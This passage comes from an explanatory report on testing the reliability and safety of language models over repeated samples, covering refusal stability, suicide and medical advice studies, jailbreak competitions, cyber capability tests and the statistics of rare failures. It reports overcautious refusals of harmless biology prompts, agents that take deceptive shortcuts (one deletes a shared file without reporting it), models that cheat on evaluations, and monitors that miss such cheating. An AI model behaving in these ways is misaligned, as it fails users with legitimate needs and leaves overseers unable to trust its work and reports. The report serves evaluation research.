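The answer is to report the rate at several values of k and let readers choose the one that fits their use. A weekly report requires 52 successes for a year without mistakes. If each report has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect year is 59%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that deal with software incidents, gives enough figures to start such a curve:

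| Model | One attempt | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% | 9.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate of succeeding on every attempt drops by 18 points between one attempt and three, but by only 8 more between three and five. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded five times in a row only 7% of the time. The slower decline means it nearly always completes some tasks, and with more attempts the rate will level off at the share of tasks it never fails.

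These rates are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the shortcut (c/n)^k. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. Each model made 300 attempts, but at only 20 tasks, so the 95% interval for Astra's single-attempt rate runs from 43% to 74%.

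## Does a model that gives one safe answer give another?

A model that refuses a dangerous request once will usually refuse it again, but models refuse some requests in one answer and help with them in the next. Harmful compliance, where the model helps with something it should have declined, can appear in some answers to a prompt and not in others. So can needless refusal, where the model turns down a legitimate request, such as a question about where to find support in a crisis.

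### Four small models and 876 harmful requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, switched between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request repeatedly. Each model answered each of 876 requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five random seeds. This produced 70,080 answers across the four models.

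Another language model sorted each answer into one of three groups: refusal, partial help with warnings, or full compliance. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded all four models, and Llama 3.1 70B graded two of them as well. The two graders agreed on 89% of the answers they both read. Larsen then calculated a stability index for each prompt:

stability index = answers in the most common group / all 20 answers

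A prompt with 16 refusals, three partial answers and one full answer has an index of 0.8.

| Model | Average stability index | Prompts with mixed verdicts | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complied with every request would score a perfect 1. Gemma 3 was the most stable of the four models and also refused least often.

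Across all 20 answers, 24.9% of prompts had mixed verdicts, but some of these came from combining four temperatures. With five answers per prompt at a single temperature, the average was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Many of the changes were also mild, since the 24.9% fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal.

The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, caused some of the variation too. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text all five times for 154 prompts, but the grader labeled the identical texts differently on nine of them. The grader therefore accounts for at least nine of the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its verdict at that temperature.

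For Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Requests with obvious warning words, such as "bomb", tended to get more consistent verdicts. The flip rates are therefore little evidence of how often verdicts change on the most dangerous requests. These models were small and are now old, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

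### Are three samples per prompt enough?

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for a decision about deployment. Larsen based this advice only on the Llama 3.1 8B answers, treating the most common of the 20 verdicts on each prompt as the correct label and checking how often a smaller sample gave the same label. One sample did so 92.4% of the time, three samples about 95%, and ten about 98%.

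The probability that a randomly chosen answer matches the most common verdict equals the stability index. The 7.6% is therefore the average share of answers that differ from that verdict, and a second run would misclassify a partly different set of prompts. By the same reasoning, one sample would misclassify about 3.5% of prompts for Gemma 3 and 6.2% for each Qwen model.

Even by this standard, three samples are not quite enough at a temperature of 1. In a later revision of the paper, they matched the majority of five only 94.8% of the time. This figure is also somewhat inflated, because the three samples were among the five used to set the correct label.

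A bigger problem is that agreeing with the majority doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and helps the other 5%. The majority verdict is "refuses", so a tester who reaches that verdict has classified the prompt correctly, but one user in 20 still gets a harmful answer. The table shows what a tester would see at different failure rates:

| Chance that one answer is harmful | Three answers all safe | Ten answers all safe | At least two of three answers safe |
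|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 99.97% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 99% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 90% |

A tester who follows the advice for deployment and collects ten answers from a model with a 5% failure rate will see no failures 60% of the time. If a failure appears, a majority vote will discard it. How low a failure rate the tester can claim after seeing no failures depends on the number of samples.

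The advice is more useful for labeling individual prompts, for example to find which topics a model usually refuses. For the overall refusal rate, one sample per prompt already gives the correct value on average, as with any single-answer rate.

### Thirty questions about suicide, 100 times each

In a 2025 study by the research institute RAND, a team led by Ryan McBain put 30 suicide-related questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. The team ran the test in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, so all three models are now out of date.

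ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, and none of the three chatbots answered the very-high-risk ones. McBain described "significant variability" between these extremes in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), McBain described errors in both directions, with ChatGPT answering one high-risk question every time and Gemini generally declining even low-risk questions.

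In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues tested newer models in a follow-up study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They put the same 30 questions to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times in the public app and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that developers use to build their own products. A language model then judged whether each answer was direct, meaning it gave specific information or guidance on the question.

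Their counts for each question show how often the apps gave some direct answers and some indirect ones:

| App | Questions with mixed results, out of 30 | Questions with at least ten answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Llama 4 Scout) | 16 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 15 | 8 |
| Grok (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 8 | 3 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 3 | 1 |

The last column is safer to rely on. The grader matched human judgments 96.3% of the time, so one or two odd results in 100 could be grading errors.

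A direct answer can be harmful or helpful depending on the question. ChatGPT's app directly answered one very-high-risk question 25 times out of 100. Gemini's did so 83 times, and Claude's never did. But when the user wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, a direct answer was usually the right response. Claude's app gave one every time, ChatGPT's 95 times, Gemini's 91 and Llama's 90. Grok's app never did, although the Grok model answered all 100 times through the API.

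Grok's app directly answered a question about online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts 53 times out of 100. Some indirect replies to such questions still included a crisis line or a link, so they did not necessarily leave the user without help. Cantor and colleagues did not rate how harmful or useful each answer was.

The five chatbots gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time through the API, compared with 4.6% in the apps. Cantor and colleagues warn that a company's own chatbot can seem safe while a game or counseling service built on the same model lacks its protections.

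### Medical advice

People also ask chatbots whether they should see a doctor about a symptom. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases, ten times each at default settings. The models had to choose between emergency care, a non-emergency appointment and self-care at home.

The model o4-mini-high, from April 2025, gave the right advice all ten times on 21 cases, some of the time on 20, and never on the other four. Most errors in the study were advice to see a doctor when the person could have stayed at home. Such advice wastes time and money and can make anxious people more anxious, but it is usually less dangerous than missing an emergency.

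Only GPT-5 missed either of the two emergency cases. With reasoning switched on, it recognized the emergency in 17 of 20 answers. Every model got one of the cases right every time, so all three misses were among GPT-5's ten answers to the other. A majority vote over those ten answers would have been correct. If the true failure rate on that case is 30%, three samples would include no misses about a third of the time. GPT-5 has since been replaced, and two cases are too few to estimate how often a model misses emergencies in general.

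OpenAI also has a health product, ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race or gender. In emergency cases, 51.6% of its answers gave advice that was not urgent enough. In another test, of seven cases involving suicidal thoughts, the product's crisis message appeared unpredictably across 224 answers.

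The versions were not identical, so sampling may not explain all of the inconsistency. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that the main test's emergencies covered only two conditions, and that changing the details had little effect on the advice. The 960 answers therefore amounted to far fewer than 960 independent tests. ChatGPT Health did well on other, more typical emergencies that the team added later.

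### Law and computer security

Legal questions can have two defensible answers, so inconsistent answers don't always indicate an error. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from US appeals cases that had divided the judges. They asked three models, all now out of date, who should win, 20 times per question at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in either and found that they differed only in how they weighed the same arguments.

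Even so, a client who reads one of those answers sees a confident case for one side and no sign that the same model also argues for the other. Claude 3.5 was more consistent but no better at matching the courts' decisions. It agreed with them 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%, both barely better than chance.

A model's answers to a security question can conflict even when each is rated highly. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, took 270 requests for advice from WildChat and put each to five models ten times at default settings. When asked whether HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 gave one answer that listed two guarantees, encryption and a check of the site's domain, and another that described encryption as the only guarantee. Both scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

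The same study found harmful compliance in only some runs. In one case, the user wanted to send pornographic material to strangers. Three graders judged that Llama 4 failed to refuse in four, three and one of its ten answers, respectively. A tester could therefore report a failure rate of 10% to 40% for the same ten answers, depending on the grader.

### Two people with the same question

If a chatbot gives one kind of answer with probability p and the other kind the rest of the time, the chance that two people with the same question get different kinds is:

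chance of different answers = 2p(1 − p)

If two people ask Grok's app the question about crisis resources, there is about a 50% chance that one gets a safe answer and the other doesn't. For GPT-5 and the emergency it missed three times in ten, the chance is 42%. Each person sees only one answer and has no reason to think that someone else was told something different. People in a crisis are also unlikely to ask again just to test the chatbot.

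Variation between answers makes problems harder to report and confirm. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a question 5% of the time, and a user reports one. A company employee who tries the question once has a 95% chance of getting a safe answer, and may then conclude that the user misremembered or did something unusual. The employee would need to try 14 times to have an even chance of seeing a harmful answer. A saved copy of the conversation is much better evidence than an attempt to repeat it.

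If a model is always wrong about one kind of case, the harm falls only on people with that problem, but all of them get bad advice. A consistent error is also easier to find than an occasional one, because a single test of the right question will reveal it.

Some needless refusals are consistent in this way. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 biology prompts to three versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave almost identical results. Version 4.7 newly refused 23 of the prompts by majority verdict, and 21 of those were harmless. The change showed up in 112 pairs of answers, and 23 prompts could produce at most 115, so the new refusals were nearly unanimous and asking again would have helped little. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The model was no better at catching potentially dangerous requests, because the earlier versions had already refused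 all of them.

### Does a lower temperature make a model safer?

Larsen recommends lower temperatures for uses where safety is critical. Lowering the temperature made verdicts more consistent, reducing mixed verdicts from 19.4% to 7.8%. It does not make them fully repeatable, because server load and rounding can still change the text. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

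As in the car-wash arithmetic, lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it makes them safer only if the model already favors the safe answer. If one early token decides whether the model refuses a harmful request, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts a 5% compliance rate to 0.3% but raises a 60% rate to 69%. The same applies to needless refusals.

Larsen's own results do not show that a lower temperature reduced harmful compliance. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied in 5.9% of its answers across all four temperatures, but in only 3.0% at a temperature of 1, the lowest rate of the four. Larsen suspects that the answers at that temperature were less coherent rather than safer. If so, the lower rate is not a reason to prefer a high temperature.

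Several of these studies include models that were stable and wrong:

- Among the five models in the security study, Llama 4 was the most consistent and had the lowest average quality, 6.7 out of 10. GPT-5.5 was almost as consistent and scored 8.7.
- GPT-4.5, one of the models that Kopka and colleagues tested, was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times on every medical case. It never once recommended self-care, so it was wrong every time on all 13 cases where that was the right advice.
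- Through the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a direct answer to one very-high-risk question about suicide all 100 times.

In a more recent study, *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. They sent the identical request 12 times for each of 30 contracts. The model never changed an answer, and it was right about 25 contracts and wrong about the other five.

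They then took 93 more contracts and asked about each one 12 times, varying how they presented the question. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 12 identical answers for 76 contracts, and 8% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Jev, a system that chooses from a fixed list of answers, was unanimous more often, for 84 contracts, but 20% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

A low temperature is still a reasonable choice for a product that handles a small set of known requests, where the developer can check the usual answer to each one and fix the bad ones. The setting then prevents some of the rare departures from the approved answers. It helps less in an open-ended chatbot, because users phrase their questions in ways that nobody has checked, and a model that answers one wording consistently may give a different answer to another.

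It also matters that the test and the product use the same temperature. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, but all of those answers were generated at temperature zero. If the product runs at a temperature of 1, its users will get answers that vary much more, and a test at temperature zero will miss that variation. For models with a fixed temperature, such as Claude Fable 5, developers have to test the variation that users will get.

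## How should the number of samples enter a safety claim?

A company that offers a chatbot may want to know how many harmful answers its ordinary users will get. It may also want to know whether someone who keeps asking for forbidden help will eventually receive it. A government may be more concerned with whether a model could carry out a dangerous task at all, such as breaking into a company's network. Each of these concerns calls for a different figure:

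| Concern | Relevant figure |
|---|---|
| Harm in ordinary use | Failure rate per answer × number of answers |
| Misuse by someone who can retry | Chance of at least one failure in k attempts |
| Dangerous capability | What the model can achieve with many attempts and a large computing budget |

The failure rate per answer is the chance that one sampled answer breaks a stated safety requirement, and it is the safety counterpart of the single-answer success rate. The chance of at least one failure in k attempts works like pass@k, with an unsafe answer in place of a correct one. Because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another, a model with a low failure rate per answer can still fail often against someone who retries.

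### Small rates and billions of answers

For ordinary use, the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

expected failures = number of answers × failure rate per answer

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If they each sent an average of 25 messages a week, they would send 2.5 billion a day in total. At one failure per million answers, there would be 2,500 failures a day, or about 900,000 a year. A typical user would have only about a 0.13% chance of seeing a failure in a year. So a failure rate can be negligible for each user and still cause a lot of harm overall.

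The rate has to be an average over the messages that people really send. Most safety tests use requests that the testers chose because they are risky. If a model fails on 1% of such requests, it would be wrong to multiply 1% by 2.5 billion. The developer also needs to know how common these requests are:

expected failures = number of answers × share of requests of this kind × failure rate on them

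If one message in 10,000 is of the risky kind, a 1% failure rate again gives 2,500 failures a day. The developer can estimate that share from its logs, but outside testers usually can't. They can therefore compare models' failure rates on the same prompts, but not predict how many failures will occur in actual use.

### What can a test with no failures rule out?

Suppose a tester collects n answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

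upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The shortcut is accurate for large n but too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula:

| Independent answers, none of them failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A thousand clean answers are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. For a service that gives 2.5 billion answers a day, that would be 7.5 million failures a day. This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But a developer who wants to claim a rate below one in a million from ordinary sampling alone needs about three million clean answers.

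A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.47% for 1,000 answers. A tester who discards a failure as a fluke, or reruns the test until it shows no failures, can no longer use the 3/n rule.

### Ten prompts with 100 answers each

The 3/n rule assumes that samples are independent and drawn from the use that the claim covers. A tester who collects 100 answers to each of ten prompts has 1,000 answers but has tested only ten prompts.

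Suppose a model always fails on 10% of the prompts its users might send and never fails on the rest. A tester who picks ten prompts at random and collects 1,000 answers across them has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no failures. With one answer to each of 1,000 randomly picked prompts, the chance is practically zero.

If the ten prompts are a random sample of real use, the upper bound on the overall failure rate depends on how much risk varies between prompts. The bound is 0.3% if all prompts are equally risky, but it can be as high as 26%, the same as for ten single answers, if the model either always or never fails on each prompt. A tester who knows nothing about how much prompts differ should use 26%. The 0.3% bound does hold for the average failure rate over those ten prompts, which may be what the tester wants if, for example, those prompts are the ten questions a company's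 customers ask most.

Counting repeated answers to one benchmark question as answers to separate questions makes the error bar too small. In a safety claim, the same mistake can hide a serious danger. The studies that asked chatbots 30 questions about suicide 100 times each gave good estimates for those 30 questions, but were much less informative about the many other ways a person in crisis might write to a chatbot.

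Repeated answers to the same prompt are still useful for estimating the risk from people who can retry.

### When someone can ask again

Retries help attackers, because a single harmful answer may be all they need. How much retries help depends on how the failures are spread across prompts, which an average leaves out. In the table, all three hypothetical models have an average failure rate of 1%:

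| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts at one prompt | 100 attempts at one prompt | One attempt at each of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% of prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 7% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 63% |

If a model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen prompt have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. If the model instead always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, that chance stays at 1% however many times the prompt is repeated, because the outcome depends only on which prompt was chosen.

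Someone who tries 100 different prompts has a 63% chance of at least one failure, whichever of the three models they use (last column). Stable refusals therefore offer less protection than the third column might suggest. A safety report needs to specify whether "100 attempts" means 100 samples of one prompt or a search through many prompts.

The spread of failure rates also determines how fast the risk grows across a whole test. For any single prompt that can fail, the chance of getting through k attempts without a failure shrinks exponentially as k grows, but the average of that chance over many prompts can shrink much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this slower pattern, a power law, in math problems, formal proofs and attempts to get around the safeguards of models that read images. The paper attributes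 the pattern to many cases having tiny success rates. The likely cases succeed within a few attempts, and the less likely ones gradually succeed with further attempts.

A tester can therefore forecast the result of many attempts from the distribution of success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues report that this takes 100 to 10,000 times less computing than running all the attempts and fitting a curve to the averages. The forecast still requires several samples per prompt.

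### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies the same idea to the gap in scale between tests and products. A safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas a popular model handles billions of queries a day. The paper's method uses a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set of prompts of the same kind.

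They start by measuring the failure rate of each test prompt, which they call its elicitation probability, even if it is far too low to show up in a few samples. When the failure is one exact harmful sentence, they can calculate this rate without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. A tester can measure a chance of one in 100 million this way without generating 100 million answers.

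The next step converts each failure rate p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score of at least ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes they follow the one called the Gumbel distribution.

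On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure rate by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a rate of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 will have a rate of 10%. A tester who had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures, and so would have had no warning of these higher rates.

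The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single prompt fails often, because many small risks add up.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst failure rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried.

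A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds nothing, but some of the forecasts were much worse. The average error across all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors amounted to less than two percentage points.

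For safety, the direction of an error matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method, which fitted a line to the highest ten scores, underestimated the worst failure rate 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments counted only one exact wording as a failure, although a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, taking at least 100 samples per prompt and checking each for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. The researchers also tested the method without attackers by having a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different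 system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 on questions where no system prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

The biggest assumption is that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. It may fail in the cases that matter most, because attackers change their requests in response to what the model does and ordinary users find new uses for it. The line is also based on only ten prompts, which makes it sensitive to chance, and a small test may not contain any of the unusual prompts that cause the worst failures.

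Another problem is how far the forecast extrapolates. The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to 2.5 billion is a 2.5-million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but they could not afford to check. A high forecast is a good reason to fix a model before release, but a low one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

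When a failure can take many forms, the method needs repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. *Predicting rare LLM failures*, a 2026 follow-up, proposes a way to estimate the probability of a rare behavior from fewer samples. With fewer samples per prompt, testers could cover more prompts, which would help with the ten-prompt problem but would not make the test prompts more like real use.

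### How testers report repeated attempts

Some system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, give attackers' success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which is much more informative than a single rate. If the rates are 1%, 10% and 63%, the model fails occasionally on almost anything, like the one in the top row of the earlier table. Rates of 1%, 7% and 10% mean that the model has a limited set of weak points, which the developer may be able to find and fix.

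Single rates are still common. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives one refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past a refusal, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Repeating a request would add nothing if the same 8.5% of requests always got through. Some answers that aren't refusals may also be useless to the attacker, so the rate of harmful help could be lower than 8.5%.

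The security company Gray Swan publishes independent test results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The main figure for misuse is the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on requests about biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are suitable for comparing models, but the risk from someone who can retry is higher, and readers can't tell from these rates how much higher.

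Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. One ended on November 27, 2026, after 4,508 participants had made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the least resistant. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 26% in 100 attempts and 95% in 1,000.

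The same results show that attempts are not independent in this way. Participants made an average of more than 1,200 attempts each. At a constant 2.8% success rate per attempt, almost everyone who made that many would have succeeded, but only 26% of participants ever did. A few enthusiasts probably made most of the attempts, and skill, targets and models all varied. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from a typical participant and understates the danger from the best ones. An "attempt" here is a single message, so the rate isn't comparable with one that counts whole conversations.

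An earlier competition had similar results. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%. Every system still failed at least once, as The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports. This is unsurprising, since each model faced more than 80,000 attempts on average. "Every model failed" and "97% of attacks failed" both accurately summarize the competition, but a reader needs the number of attempts to interpret either.

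Gray Swan measures cheating in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. Its test gives agents everyday tasks and measures the share of runs in which they take a forbidden or deceptive shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. In December 2026, the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

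A company that runs 1,000 similar tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra should expect about eight cases of cheating, compared with about 41 for Fable 5.2. But these rates are averages over only 25 scenarios, with repeated runs of each variant. An agent that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company using that agent would see far more than eight cases per 1,000 tasks, or possibly none, depending on whether its work resembled that one scenario.

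### What a model can do with many attempts

With a dangerous capability, it is often easy to tell which attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a network, for example, can easily tell whether they got in. The usual objection to pass@k, that someone has to pick out the right answer, doesn't apply in such cases. If an attempt also takes few resources and failure has few consequences, the relevant figure is close to pass@k, and the single-attempt rate understates the risk.

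In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak defenses. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 20%, a single attempt would have had an 80% chance of failing, and three attempts would all have failed about half the time. Five attempts would have included at least one success 67% of the time. Reporting that GPT-5.5 "failed" would have been badly misleading, and it would also have been misleading to report that it "can" do the task without giving the number of successes and attempts.

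AISI gave counts again in December 2026, for a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier one, it had no weakness that the designers had planted on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
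| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The 3/n rule works for successes too. Twelve successes out of 12 put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 78%, so even 12 runs are strong evidence that it can solve this network dependably. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 were on the same one. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, which makes little difference to a claim about capability but would matter for a claim about reliability.

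GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. If it had ten attempts, for example, failing all of them would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. A test that finds no dangerous capability needs as many attempts as a test that finds no harmful answers.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasizes that the tests ran with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public can get the models to do. This setup is right for measuring capability, since safeguards can fail and someone may steal a model. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and there were no active defenders. The risk from the public product depends on what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail over repeated attempts.

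The length of each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. An agent that stops after an hour may fail at a task it would complete in fifteen hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit on computing changed how capable the models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how quickly the leading models seemed to be improving. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) explains that if a model's score levels off at a fairly small budget, the score at that point is an adequate summary. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, it mainly reflects where the testers stopped.

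Testing with large budgets and many attempts is expensive, so AISI has released a program that decides where further runs are worth the money. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it continues where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method removed 57% to 97% of the runs in an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each. The method is more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. The tester still has to choose the required precision. An item with ten failures in a row may need no more runs if the tester only wants the average score, but it could still have a success rate of 10% or 20%, which is not negligible if the task is dangerous.

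### Grading errors and severity

Every count of failures depends on something that recognizes them. With thousands of answers, that is usually another language model. If the grader catches only a share d of the real failures, the upper bound for a test with no reported failures rises to about:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If the grader catches 80% of failures, the bound for 1,000 clean answers rises only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.37%. But this correction is valid only if the grader misses failures at random. If it never recognizes a certain kind of failure, no number of samples will reveal it.

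AISI took this problem into account when it measured how often models cheated on its cybersecurity tests. It used a language model to review each run and checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

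False alarms are the bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. Among a million answers, it would flag about 10,000 safe ones and at most 100 harmful ones, so the reported failure rate would be about 100 times too high. People can fix this by reading the flagged answers, which is far less work than reading all one million. A very low failure rate based only on a model's grading deserves little trust.

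Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so a single count of them can combine negligible incidents with severe ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents in which users publicly reported that an AI agent had misbehaved. A language model rated 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These shares are unreliable estimates of the true mix, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to post about dramatic incidents than dull ones. The collection also doesn't count the runs that went well, so it cannot provide a failure rate.

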